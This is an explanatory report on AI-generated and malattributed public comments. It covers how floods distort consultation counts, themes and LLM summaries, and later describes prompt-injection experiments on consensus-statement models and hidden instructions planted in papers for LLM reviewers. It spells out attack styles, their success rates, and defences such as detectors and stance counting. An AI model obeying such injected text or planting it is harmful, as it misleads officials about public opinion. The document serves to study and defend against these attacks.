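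As people have repeated the accusation, they have come to state it as fact. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) refers to more than 20,000 "AI-generated comments". Associations of Californian cities and counties wrote to the legislature that a consultant had "used AI tools to generate twenty thousand emails" and that "many" of the people contacted had denied knowledge of them, when the number was three. Their letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI and public comment. Planning Magazine was more careful, reporting that an AI platform "may have helped generate" the emails.

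If the residents did not agree to send the emails, the emails were malattributed, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

### Effect on the vote, and the aftermath

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, though neither news organisation named a member whom they had persuaded. The rules would have passed if two members had changed sides, so even a modest influence could have been decisive. But the board also faced other pressure. Klink said that almost 40 local governments, almost 100 business and community groups and a Democratic candidate for governor had opposed the rules. Takemura said that the gas company and its allies had spread misleading information about the rules and urged mayors to testify against them. A federal prosecutor appointed by President Trump had warned the board that his office would go to court to challenge any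 ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the board's meeting, and many of those who opposed the rules were worried about costs.

In March 2026, the Sierra Club sent a letter on behalf of 22 state and local officials asking California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and four district attorneys to investigate. Canary Media reported that month that no formal investigation had begun, and none of the five prosecutors appears to have announced one since.

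The legislature did pass a law, signed on 30 September 2026 and reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), that forbids anyone to "knowingly use artificial intelligence to falsely represent" that a person submitted information to a government agency. People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as they send no more than an ordinary person plausibly would. The bill's author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, cited the air district's emails as a reason for it. Yet if Clevinger's denial is true, the ban would probably not have covered those emails, because it applies only to misrepresentation carried out with AI. The First Amendment Coalition, a free speech group that opposed the bill, had told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that fraudulent bulk emails have "analog equivalents" and that agencies already have tools to deal with them.

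### Similar complaints elsewhere

While the board of the Bay Area Air District, the San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator, was considering air pollution rules, its members received emails sent through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI features. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026) attributes the campaign to the Common Sense Coalition, an industry association backed by the Bay Area Council, a business group. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people who said they had not agreed to the emails sent in their names. One of them, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, told the paper that his letter was forged.

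Ten denials are better evidence of forgery than three, but they don't show how common it is, because reporters on such a story look for victims instead of sampling at random.

In North Carolina, CiviClick worked on a campaign for a proposed gas pipeline. E&E News reported in 2025 that two county commissioners had replied to emails that appeared to come from constituents, and learned that those people had not sent the emails and knew nothing about them. Kreps and Kriner's experiment counted a reply as a sign that a letter had seemed credible, but here the replies exposed the problem because the emails carried the names of real people who could answer.

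All of these complaints are based on people's denials that they sent a message. The denials are evidence that messages were attributed to the wrong people, but they do not show that a language model wrote the text.

By contrast, a British service called Objector openly uses generative AI to help real people oppose building projects near their homes. The Guardian, as quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that the software scans a planning application, ranks the possible grounds for objection as high, medium or low impact, and writes the objection letter. It can also write a speech for the planning committee and make a video to "influence councillors". A Kent couple designed it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours fighting a plan to turn a nearby building into a mosque. As a result of such services, planning officers may receive far more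 objections, and longer ones, all under real names.

### How common is it?

The broadest survey so far covers much more than public consultations. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for what they call agentic flooding, an AI-driven surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a government service. The term covers honest requests as well as fraudulent ones, so it includes someone using a chatbot to claim a benefit she is entitled to.

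They searched 12 countries and 13 areas of government, using language models to find and document candidates and a human reviewer to make the final decisions. A case entered the dataset only if it met three conditions:

1. There was a specific, plausible way in which AI could make the service cheaper to use, for example by writing a complaint that people can submit online.
2. An official statement or another good source showed that demand had changed in a way that fitted this mechanism. Rising volume alone did not count.
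3. The government itself, or a reputable outside source such as an established newspaper, attributed the change to AI.

Of 2,288 candidate cases, 84 passed screening, from 11 jurisdictions. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources did in the other 26. In 87% of cases, the suspected cause was that AI made text easy to produce, while people did the rest of the work by hand. Requests became more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50; both happened in 42. Most of the people involved seemed to be acting in good faith, although a few cases were organised hostile campaigns.

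Only about a quarter of the cases concern channels such as consultations and freedom of information requests. They include comments on environmental assessments in Germany, consultations on local plans in the UK and consultations on Japan's energy strategy. German and Japanese authorities dismissed some of the responses in batches, and Japanese authorities also blocked certain internet addresses. In 21 of the 84 cases, governments responded by introducing their own AI tools, including tools that analyse the sentiment of public comments. Suspected AI text is therefore one reason governments adopt aggregators.

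Schmitz and colleagues say their data cannot show that AI caused any of these surges, or how common such surges are. Demand for public services rises for many reasons, and some of the increases in the dataset began before ChatGPT's release. Only 25 of the cases have figures for volume over time. The search collected only positive cases, so it does not show how many services saw no change.

The third condition is the weakest, because it treats an accusation as evidence. The paper argues that any alternative explanation would require independent mistakes by officials and reporters across many countries and services. But the mistakes need not be independent, because officials everywhere read the same news about AI, and AI is a convenient explanation for a backlog. The Californian emails show how this can happen. A reputable newspaper linked a surge to an AI platform, and the company then denied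 having used AI. The condition could also cause an undercount, since it leaves out any surge that nobody publicly linked to AI.

A much smaller count points the other way. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* examined every comment in two recent FCC proceedings, one on the move to internet-based telephone networks and one on satellite licensing. The think tank, based on work by Scott Wallsten and Nathaniel Lovin, ran all 144 comments through an AI-text detector called Pangram. The detector classified 131 as fully human and two as fully AI-generated, and it found some trace of AI in the other 11. (Wallsten had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write the article itself, and the article says so at the top.)

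One comment from the middle group, a filing by the satellite company Embratel, shows why a simple count of AI comments can mislead. The detector found almost no AI text in the opening sections, which covered the company's background and its views on foreign ownership. It gave much higher scores to later sections with more routine arguments, including 79% for a numbered list of proposals. The company's lawyers most likely used AI to help draft parts of a filing that stated the company's real position.

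Detectors make mistakes, but the main limitation is the choice of proceedings. Companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations wrote most of these comments, and fake comments from citizens would have served little purpose in either docket. The result is good evidence that AI had not overrun routine, technical rulemaking at the FCC, but it is little guide to disputes over gas heaters or net neutrality, where someone might pay for the appearance of public anger. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Schmitz and colleagues looked for problems across a dozen countries, while the Technology Policy Institute checked two dockets where problems were unlikely. Nobody has yet measured what share of comments in contested consultations is AI-generated.

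### Cost, wording and effort

Mass commenting was already cheap before generative AI, as the Californian student who submitted 7.7 million invented comments showed. Generative AI has made it cheap to produce many comments that don't repeat each other. Weiss put the cost of his attack at less than $100, or under 10 cents a comment, whereas the broadband industry's campaign had cost about 50 cents for each fake. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Weiss did not price his own time and did not need names, as his script had only a comment box to fill in. Although a language model can invent a name, it can't supply a real resident who will confirm the comment when an official calls. Anyone who wants that still needs a list of real people and must either get their consent or forge it.

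When every letter is worded differently, officials can't read one copy and count the rest. The content has also changed. Many of Weiss's fakes made arguments like those courts had accepted when they blocked similar Medicaid plans in other states, and US agencies must consider relevant comments. Others contained invented testimony, such as that of a social worker with over 35 years' experience in Idaho. Agencies read comments mainly for reasons and evidence, so invented testimony may do more damage than fake votes, and it could mislead even an official who discounts the totals entirely.

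The loss of effort as a sign of public concern is harder to repair. Before language models, a personal letter took time to write, and few people would spend an evening on a subject they didn't care about. Kreps and Kriner, writing for Brookings, point out that politicians have long used that effort to judge how much an issue matters to the public, especially when several constituents independently make the same point. Form letters and one-click petitions had already weakened the signal, but officials could recognise them and give them less weight. Now a letter that took ten seconds to produce can look the same as one that took an evening to write.

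Officials who can't tell fake letters from real ones have reason to discount both, which harms honest writers even if nobody sends a fake. Kreps and Kriner expect legislators to rely more on polls and town meetings.

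## How does a flood of submissions change what the AI reports?

A report on a public consultation usually gives a total number of responses, percentages for and against, a ranked list of themes, some quotations and a few pages of prose. A flood can distort all of these. Simple arithmetic gives the size of the distortion in the totals and percentages. The effect on a model's prose is much less certain, because no published experiment appears to have tested an opinion summariser on a flood of paraphrased submissions.

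### The headline count

The total number of comments is the easiest figure to inflate, and until September 2026 one person could inflate it on Regulations.gov with a single comment. People who attached a file had to state whether it contained comments from more than one person or entity. Anyone who ticked "yes" could enter a number from 1 to 999,999, and the site added whatever they entered to the public count of comments received. The field had a legitimate use, since an advocacy group might upload thousands of its members' letters in one file.

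In July 2026, Christopher Marcum, a former White House statistician, and Abigail Haddad, a data engineer, submitted a comment on a notice about managing public land and, as a test, entered 999,999 as the number of entities it represented. The notice had 310 comments beforehand, according to their post *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026). The next day the site showed more than a million. That entry equals about two-thirds of the 1.52 million comments that agencies published in an average year across all the site's rulemaking dockets between 2016 and 2025, according to Marcum and Paine's *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026).

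Journalists relied on this count when they covered a proposal by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, to give political appointees more control over federal research grants. McKenzie (2026), a reporter at the American Institute of Physics, gave the number of comments as 496,769, and other outlets said half a million. Marcum and Haddad guessed that the true figure was close to the roughly 50,000 comments OMB had posted by then, but by October OMB had posted 164,654, about a third of the number in the news.

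The remaining gap of about 332,000 doesn't prove fraud, because an organisation may have uploaded a real petition with hundreds of thousands of signatures. Nobody has shown who entered what.

*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) dates the repair using archived copies of the site's code. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September 2026. On 10 September it rewrote the label to explain that the count covers submissions received, including unpublished ones. GSA did not change the old totals, so in October the test docket still showed 1,037,743 comments received and 4,477 posted.

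Marcum and Haddad also checked a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed since January 2025. For most of them, the number of comments received was close to the number posted. One exception was a maintenance order for a single model of Airbus aircraft, with 656,575 comments received and four posted. They could not prove that someone had inflated the number, but they could think of no other explanation. Other gaps have innocent explanations. The Environmental Protection Agency often posts only one copy of a letter it has received thousands of times, which probably explains much of the gap between the 121,798 comments received and the 2,095 posted for its recent rule on protected waters.

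Restricting bulk uploads could leave agencies with many more separate texts to process, and aggregators with many more to summarise. In a reply to the July post, a reader who had audited bulk uploads from 2005 to 2020 said that only senders who were not legitimate organisations had inflated their numbers. Established groups, he said, did not want an agency to catch them lying. He suggested letting registered organisations keep uploading in bulk, perhaps with a tax number, because otherwise they would tell their supporters to comment one by one.

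### Stance percentages

Suppose that n genuine people answer a yes-or-no question and a share p of them are in favour. Someone then adds k fake answers, all opposed. The number of supporters stays at pn while the total grows, so:

reported support = pn / (n + k)

Support drops below half once pn is less than half of n + k, which happens when:

k > n(2p − 1)

In the British vaping consultation, 79.6% of the 27,921 responses favoured restricting disposable vapes. Adding 16,530 fake responses against the restriction would end that majority.

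| Fake answers, all opposed | Total answers | Reported support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27,921 | 79.6% |
| 5,000 | 32,921 | 67.5% |
| 10,000 | 37,921 | 58.6% |
| 16,530 | 44,451 | just under 50% |
| 30,000 | 57,921 | 38.4% |
| 90,835 | 118,756 | 18.7% |

The last row uses the number of bot responses that the health department received. The sender submitted about five and a half times as many as were needed to overturn the majority. An attacker can't know n or p until the consultation closes, so they have reason to send more than they need.

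The calculation assumes that everyone answered the question, but the UK government let people skip questions, so n should strictly be the number who answered this one. If a tenth of the valid respondents had skipped it, about 14,900 fakes would have been enough. The formula also counts "don't know" as not supporting the proposal. Opponents would have outnumbered supporters only after about 17,200 fakes.

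Close questions take far fewer fake answers to overturn. In the same consultation, 47% agreed with restricting vape flavours and 51% disagreed. About 1,700 fake answers in favour would have created an apparent majority for restrictions, a tenth of the number needed on disposables. An attacker who cares about several questions would do best to focus on the close ones, since a smaller flood is also less likely to be noticed.

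By the same formula, the department had to filter out at least 82% of the 90,835 bot responses to preserve the majority on disposables, and about 98% to keep the reported figure within five percentage points of the true one. A filter that missed one fake in ten would have preserved the majority but cut reported support from 79.6% to about 60%.

Using a language model to label each comment's stance doesn't change the arithmetic, and someone must still decide whether to count copies separately. Marcum and Haddad (2026) faced this choice in *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule*, which covers the roughly 51,000 comments that OMB had posted by 9 July. They used a language model to record each comment's position and concerns, checked the labels in a second pass, and separately grouped near-identical texts into campaigns. They found that 94% of comments opposed the rule and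 6% supported it. About 2,500 of the 2,900 supportive comments came from one form letter.

If each campaign counted as a single comment, support would fall from 6% to about 1%. Both figures are defensible. An agency looking for reasons needs to read the form letter only once, but an agency measuring support has reason to count all 2,500 people who signed it, provided they are real.

Marcum and Haddad conclude that the opposition was "overwhelmingly grassroots rather than orchestrated", because only about one opposing comment in eight came from a form-letter campaign. This conclusion is less certain than the count itself. They report that scientific societies mobilised their members through platforms that helped people write their responses. These letters may be sincere and differ in wording, but they still come from an organised campaign. Grouping comments by text can identify copied ones,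 but it can't distinguish organised comments from spontaneous ones.

### Themes

Removing exact copies catches letters that repeat a template word for word but misses paraphrases, because changing a single word makes a text count as new. Looser matching catches some paraphrases, but it may also merge genuine letters that happen to make the same point.

Imagine that 10,000 people answer an open question, and that the most common theme, the cost to households, appears in 2,000 of their answers. An attacker who wants a different theme at the top has several options:

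- With 3,000 copies of one letter, an aggregator that removes exact duplicates sees one extra text, and the ranking stays as it was.
- With 3,000 paraphrases of one argument, the new theme appears in 23% of answers and takes first place. Household cost drops from 20% to 15%, although nobody has changed their mind about it.
- With 3,000 texts divided equally among four arguments, four new themes appear at just under 6% each. They look like separate concerns from separate groups of people.
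- With 3,000 texts that each make all four arguments, all four themes reach 23% and fill the top four places.

The last option works because tools such as Britain's Consult can tag one answer with several themes. An attacker can therefore add more tags by putting more arguments in each text, as well as by submitting more texts. Even 527 such texts would put all four themes above 5%, the level at which Consult's evaluators began to track a theme's rank.

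A flood can also remove genuine themes from a report. If 600 of the 10,000 people mention access for disabled users, that theme appears in 6% of submissions. Just over 2,000 fake submissions on any other subject would push it below 5%, and a report that lists only themes above 5% would leave it out.

Marcum and Haddad's data show that the treatment of copies can change how common a theme appears in a real docket. Almost all the supportive comments cited preventing waste, fraud and abuse, and little else. Supportive comments raising this theme make up more than 5% of the docket when every copy is counted, but would fall to about 1% if each campaign were counted as one comment.

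### Quotations

Readers often remember quotations better than percentages, and quotations also influence how officials interpret the themes. In the vaping consultation, the officials who named the themes looked at representative quotes from each group of responses. If most of a group's responses are fake, most of the quotes probably will be too. If 60% are fake and an official reads five at random, the chance that all five are genuine is about 1%.

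Choosing "representative" quotations instead of random ones could make this worse. Software often picks the texts closest to the middle of a group. Paraphrases written from a single brief are likely to cluster tightly, so they may shift the middle towards themselves and then be the texts nearest to it. This follows from how the method works, but nobody seems to have measured it on consultation responses.

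An invented comment may also be more quotable. The fabricated social worker in Max Weiss's experiment, with her 35 years in Idaho, gives an editor more detail to quote than a real person who writes "I agree with this".

### Too much text to read at once

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at a time. When the submissions to a consultation exceed that limit, or reading them all would cost too much, the operator either gives the model a sample or divides them into batches and merges the results.

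A random sample contains about the same share of fake responses as the full set, which leaves less room for genuine ones. Suppose the vaping bots had written comments, and an official had drawn 1,000 of the 118,756 responses for a model to read. About 765 would have been fake and 235 genuine. If only 0.5% of the genuine respondents, about 140 people, had raised a particular concern, a sample of 1,000 genuine responses would miss it less than 1% of the time. The flooded sample would miss it about 31% of the time, leaving the model unable to report it.

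*Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) describes a method for summarising reviews and other online opinions that first selects a small subset balanced across topics, so that the summary doesn't overemphasise the majority. This should help against a flood that repeats one argument, because thousands of paraphrases would share the places reserved for one topic. But it could backfire if the flood is disguised as several independent concerns, since each invented topic would get its own places.

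With batches, the result depends on how the operator fills them. If the responses are in random order, every batch of 100 in the vaping example would contain about 76 fakes. A point that 4% of genuine respondents make would appear about four times in a clean batch but only once in a flooded one, so a model listing the main topics might well omit it. The merging step can't recover a topic that is missing from every list. Hundreds of lists would also feature the same fake argument prominently, which could easily look like broad agreement.

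If submissions were instead batched in order of arrival, bot texts would fill some batches almost completely and leave others nearly clean, because bots often submit in bursts. Small genuine themes would have a better chance of surviving in the nearly clean batches.

Consult uses its agree-or-disagree labels to sort answers into batches. If each batch held answers from only one side, a flood of opposing comments would make it harder for genuine opponents, whose side it was meant to help, to get their reasons into the report. Supporters' reasons would be unaffected. In the vaping consultation, about 5,000 valid respondents opposed restrictions on disposables, and the bots would have outnumbered them by 18 to 1.

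### The written summary

The nearest evidence on repetition comes from a study of facts rather than opinions. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 openly downloadable language models two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event. One table came from a government body and the other from a social media user. Made to choose between them, the models on average leaned towards the government's version.

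The researchers then showed the social media table twice. All 13 models leaned towards its version, even when both copies came from the same user. The repetition shifted the models' probabilities by about 30 percentage points on average. When the table appeared once but named two users as its sources, the shift was only about 6 points, and the models still favoured the government's version. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but usually did not remove it.

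This suggests that a summariser may treat a claim as better supported if it receives 1,000 versions of it than if it receives the claim once with a note that 1,000 people sent it. But the experiment used exact copies, short tables and multiple-choice answers without step-by-step reasoning, so applying the result to paraphrased opinions in a long summary is an inference. The small effect of naming a second source also suggests that removing duplicates could have a drawback. If the number of senders has little effect on the model's output, a lawful campaign by 10,000 real people could carry hardly more weight than one letter.

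An older study suggests that summaries have some resistance to flooding. In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) tested models up to GPT-4 on films with mixed reviews. They deleted the positive reviews in steps of 10% until none were left, separately did the same with the negative ones, and measured how favourable the resulting summaries were. The summaries generally changed less than the reviews did, and tended to jump between favourable and unfavourable instead of following small shifts. A moderate flood might therefore leave a summary's tone unchanged, while a somewhat larger one reverses it.

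That resistance may not carry over to consultations. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the films' original summaries during training, which would make them less responsive to changes in the reviews. A model will not have memorised a summary of the public's response to a new regulation.

The largest test on public opinion is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). The researchers recruited 300 Americans for each of ten questions, on subjects from tipping to refugee policy, and collected 3,000 written opinions. Eighteen language models summarised samples of 10 to 300 opinions on a question, three times per sample.

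To score the summaries, the researchers collected 4,500 human assessments, trained a small model on 3,600 of them and tested it on the rest. The scoring model compared each summary with each opinion in the sample and estimated how well the summary represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it was suitable for policymakers. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores ran from 0.550 for the smallest summariser to 0.622 for GPT-5-Mini, or roughly 3.4 to 4.0 on the human raters' five-point scale. The scoring model's correlation with human ratings was only about 0.48, so small differences between summarisers mean little.

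Scores rose as the sample grew from 10 to about 100 opinions, then levelled off. Models that can read more at once will miss fewer submissions, but this result gives little reason to expect them to represent a large and varied set much better. However, newer models may do better than those in the study, which date from 2025 or earlier.

The researchers also tested whether the order of comments affected two of the models, using lists of 500 and 1,000 comments. The models did not consistently represent opinions near the start or end better than those in the middle, so an attacker would gain little by submitting first or last. DeYoung and colleagues, however, found that shuffling the reviews could change a summary's verdict. The two results are compatible, because a model's output can vary with order without favouring any particular position.

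Summaries consistently represented opinions outside the mainstream less well. The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives, and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Summaries represented those who said yes less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers then used software to find opinions with unusual content, which scored about 0.036 lower than the rest across all ten questions. The difference between randomly chosen groups was about 0.001.

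A gap of 0.036 is small, about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, but it matters here because a large enough flood turns the majority view among real respondents into a minority of the text. If the same pattern held, real respondents would be outnumbered in the counts, and the prose would also cover their opinions less well. This too is an inference, because the study included no fake or duplicated opinions.

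*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) notes that many summarisers rely on how often a view appears, which can marginalise rarer but important views. Other researchers want summaries to follow frequency more closely. *REFER* (2025) prompts a model in steps to classify how often each opinion occurs, compare the draft summary with those frequencies, and revise it to match. *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization* (2023) scores a summary by how widely the source texts share its opinions.

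These are sensible ways to stop a model from exaggerating one angry review, but in a flooded consultation they would push the summary towards the fake submissions. If 60% of the submissions paraphrase one invented complaint, a summary that leads with that complaint would pass the check, and one that leads with what real people wrote would go back for correction.

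## Can a single submission take over the summary?

Flooding takes many submissions to distort a summary, but a single one might do it through prompt injection, an instruction to the model planted in the text. In the most detailed test so far, one hostile text in a small group of texts often reversed the summary's stance, although the study's main measure probably overstates the effect. Nobody knows how well the attack would work among thousands of comments.

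### How a comment becomes an instruction

The attack works because no reliable barrier separates the operator's instructions from the submissions the model reads alongside them, as the lawyers Bush and Gray (2026) explain in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*. The model may therefore follow an instruction that someone has written into a comment.

Bush and Gray distinguish direct injection, in which the attacker types into the AI tool, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants the instruction in a document that someone else later gives to the tool. An attack on a consultation is indirect, because the attacker needs only the public comment form and no access to the ministry's software.

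Access controls are a poor defence against prompt injection. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), sorts attacks by the access they require. Corrupting a model's training data or changing an application's settings requires privileged access, which the operator can restrict, but prompt injection requires only the ability to submit text, which a consultation has to give everyone. Requiring a login wouldn't solve the problem, because a verified resident can write an instruction as easily as an anonymous one.

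How much an injected instruction can affect depends on the step at which a model reads it. When Consult tags a single answer, an instruction in that answer should affect only that answer's tags. When Consult lists the topics in a batch of answers, one answer could distort the whole list. Writing a summary or consensus statement is the most exposed step, because a model reads many people's words together and produces a single text.

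### The Habermas Machine experiment

The third chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's thesis, based on a paper with Zambrano, Grandi and Hidalgo, tests that last case. It reuses opinions from a 2023 British experiment with the Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's system for drafting group statements. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how the system works:

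1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32 of them.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the winner or the top few.
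5. The members vote and write criticisms, and the system drafts a revised set of statements.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

Gudiño-Rosero's team attacked other models, which they had asked to write a consensus statement directly from the questions and opinions. They did not attack the full Habermas Machine, which might resist better because a hijacked draft could lose in the predicted votes of the other members. That protection would fail if the injection had affected every draft.

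The team used 301 questions that begin with "Should", each with three to six opinions. They set aside 62 questions for testing and used the other 239 to train a defence. A small classifier labelled each opinion as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing or ambiguous. Its labels matched GPT-4o's for 98% of 600 opinions not used in its training.

In each test group, the team then replaced one opinion with a hostile text. They planned 80 variants, some promoting the proposal and others attacking it. Some told the model to drop its task, while others gave a fake finished answer followed by a new task. The variants used five rhetorical styles: direct commands, claims that agreement was impossible, emotional appeals, false authorities and invented statistics.

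Seven models wrote statements with and without the hostile text: Llama 3.1 8B, Apertus 8B, Qwen 3.5, Ministral 3 8B, Gemma E4B, GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-4.1 Nano. The classifier labelled these statements too. The team kept only the pairs in which the statement written without an attack matched the majority of the group's opinions, which left 35,521 pairs. Their main measure, the misalignment rate, is the share of pairs in which the hostile text changed the label:

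misalignment rate = pairs with different labels / all pairs

The rate counts every change of label, including changes that the attacker would not have wanted. The chapter also reports how often statements moved to the attacker's side:

| Statement without the attack | Hostile text | Moved to the attacker's side |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | For the proposal | 79.2% |
| Disagreed | For the proposal | 58% |
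| Ambiguous | Against the proposal | 49.2% |
| Agreed | Against the proposal | 35.3% |

The misalignment rate varied by model, but all seven had a higher rate for ambiguous statements than for clear ones. Closely divided groups were therefore the easiest to tip, just as close questions are the easiest to tip by flooding.

Direct commands and claims that agreement was impossible changed the most labels. Emotional appeals, false authorities and invented statistics changed fewer. The team concludes that the models were less susceptible to persuasion than to confusing participants' text with the operator's instructions. This is plausible, but most of the persuasive texts also told the model what the statement should conclude, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects.

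The success of the "no agreement is possible" texts matters particularly for consultations, because a company that wants to delay a rule might only need a report that the public cannot agree on it, rather than a report that the public opposes it.

The team also used a language model to infer each party's position on the questions from the 2024 manifestos of British and Northern Irish parties. The parties took no part in the experiment. In nearly all the models, attacks that suited right-wing unionist parties changed more labels than attacks that suited left-wing parties favouring independence. This difference may partly reflect which questions each group of parties had taken a position on.

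### How much of the change was the attack?

The misalignment rate includes changes that have nothing to do with hijacking. Suppose three people in a group of five oppose a proposal and two support it. If a hostile text in favour replaces one opponent's text, the group has three texts in favour and two against. A fair summary would change sides even if the new text were an honest opinion. This effect is strongest in closely divided groups, so it probably accounts for some of their apparent vulnerability.

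The models were also unreliable without any attack. Statements from Llama 3.1 8B failed to match the majority 63% of the time, and those from GPT-4.1 Nano 56%. The Habermas Machine's own statements did no better than GPT-4.1 Nano's. A mismatch is not always an error, since a statement that seeks common ground in a group split three to two may reasonably take neither side. The team removed the mismatches before measuring the attacks, but some of the remaining matches will have been luck, and almost any change to the prompt could break them.

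The team's detector deleted 99.3% of the hostile texts, yet Llama's misalignment rate fell only from 57.9% to 47.7%. The few texts that got through can't explain a rate that high, so most of the remaining misalignment must have come from the model's difficulty in working out what the group thought.

The attacks still had an effect. Random error would be unlikely to move 58% of disagreeing statements to agreement, and commands would not have worked better than invented statistics if the wording of the hostile text made no difference. The figures for movement towards the attacker's side are therefore better evidence than the overall rate, although they also include some changes that an honest opinion would have caused.

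### Deleting, rewriting and counting

The team built its defence around Llama 3.1 8B, in three steps:

1. A detector called GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, itself a language model, reads every submission and replaces suspected injections with a note that an opinion has gone. It flagged 99.31% of the hostile texts and none of the genuine opinions.
2. Software converts each remaining opinion into a stance label and a short list of reasons, so the model that writes the statement never sees the original wording. Ideally, a model that attackers can't use for practice would write the reasons. The team used GPT-4.1 Nano as a stand-in.
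3. The team trains the writing model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for listing each person's stance and working out the majority before it writes the statement.

| Defence | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector, stances and reasons | 41.6% |
| All three steps | 20.2% |

Teaching the model to count reduced the rate most. Giving a model a calculator for the tally, without retraining it, brought the rate down to 29.6%. Two methods from cybersecurity research that train models to resist injected instructions reduced it only to 46% to 47%. These results fit the evidence that much of the problem lay in the counting. They also suggest a cheaper precaution. Governments could have ordinary software count the stances and then check the model's prose against the totals. That would protect the stated balance of opinion, but not the account of people's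 reasons.

Even when nobody attacked, the model with the full defence produced a statement with a different label from the ordinary model's in about 15% of cases. Under attack, 27% to 29% of the statements that should have expressed disagreement became ambiguous instead, which would still help an attacker who wanted to hide the opposition.

Gudiño-Rosero also warns that a list of reasons loses nuance, and that the model writing the list may invent or slant reasons. Losing nuance matters more in a consultation than in a poll. A nurse's detailed account of how a rule would affect night shifts might be reduced to "opposes; concerned about staffing".

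The detector's near-perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform against determined attackers. The team wrote the 40 hostile texts itself and left out attacks that look like code or gibberish to a human reader. Anyone who can run a published detector can revise a hostile text until it passes. Gudiño-Rosero regards this as a permanent limit of detection. Some instructions might also survive the conversion into reasons.

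The detector raised no false alarms, but that may not hold in real use either. The genuine opinions came from volunteers answering questions about topics such as taxes and school meals. A consultation on AI policy could attract comments that discuss prompt injection and quote examples. Deleting those comments automatically would silence real people, so an official should review whatever the detector flags.

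### From five opinions to thousands

Each group had three to six opinions, so the hostile text made up between a sixth and a third of the submissions. In a consultation with 20,000 responses, it would be one in 20,000. The other comments might dilute it, or it might still have much of its effect, since an instruction doesn't need other people's support in the way an opinion does. We can't tell which from this experiment. The seven models tested were also small or cheap, and larger ones may behave differently.

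Dividing the submissions into groups would limit the damage from one attacker. Tessler and colleagues imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each cluster, and finally among the ten clusters. Gudiño-Rosero proposes a similar arrangement to confine attacks to a small part of the process, and people could check the statement from their own table.

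But several attackers working together could exploit the same structure. Suppose each hostile text captures its table and every higher level follows the majority. Six captured tables would then decide a cluster, and six clusters would decide the final statement, so 36 well-placed people could determine the result for 1,000. Assigning people to tables at random would make this much harder to arrange.

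### Hidden instructions in papers and court filings

People have already used prompt injection outside the laboratory. Some scientists suspected that reviewers were giving their manuscripts to chatbots, and hid instructions in the files asking for a favourable review. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) credits Lin (2025) with the first systematic analysis of such manuscripts and tests whether the hidden instructions work.

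Keuper had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2024. Each model reviewed the papers unaltered, then with a short injected text praising the paper and asking for high scores, and then with one condemning it and asking for low scores. GPT-5-mini recommended acceptance for 54% of the unaltered papers, 100% of those with the praise and 0% of those with the condemnation. Four other models had almost as large a difference in acceptance rates between the two injected texts. Human reviewers had given positive scores 43% of the time.

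Three models barely reacted, but they were poor reviewers, and more than half of their reviews gave scores that were not on the conference's scale. Keuper speculates that a model which follows instructions precisely is also easier to manipulate. If so, governments can't assume that a more capable model is safer. Each model read one paper at a time, so the experiment is closer to labelling a single comment than to summarising many.

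Keuper also tested how hidden text reaches the model. White letters on a white background, or letters too small to notice, got through when the software extracted the text stored in the PDF, but not when it worked from an image of the page. An agency could therefore protect itself against invisible text by first converting uploaded files to images. Bush and Gray suggest comparing the visible page with the extracted text, though they caution that some hidden layers are legitimate, such as those that help blind readers.

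Neither method would catch an instruction in plain black text. In a court case or a peer review, the attacker has to hide the instruction because a person may read the document. In a consultation, officials who check only the themes could miss a visible instruction as easily as a hidden one.

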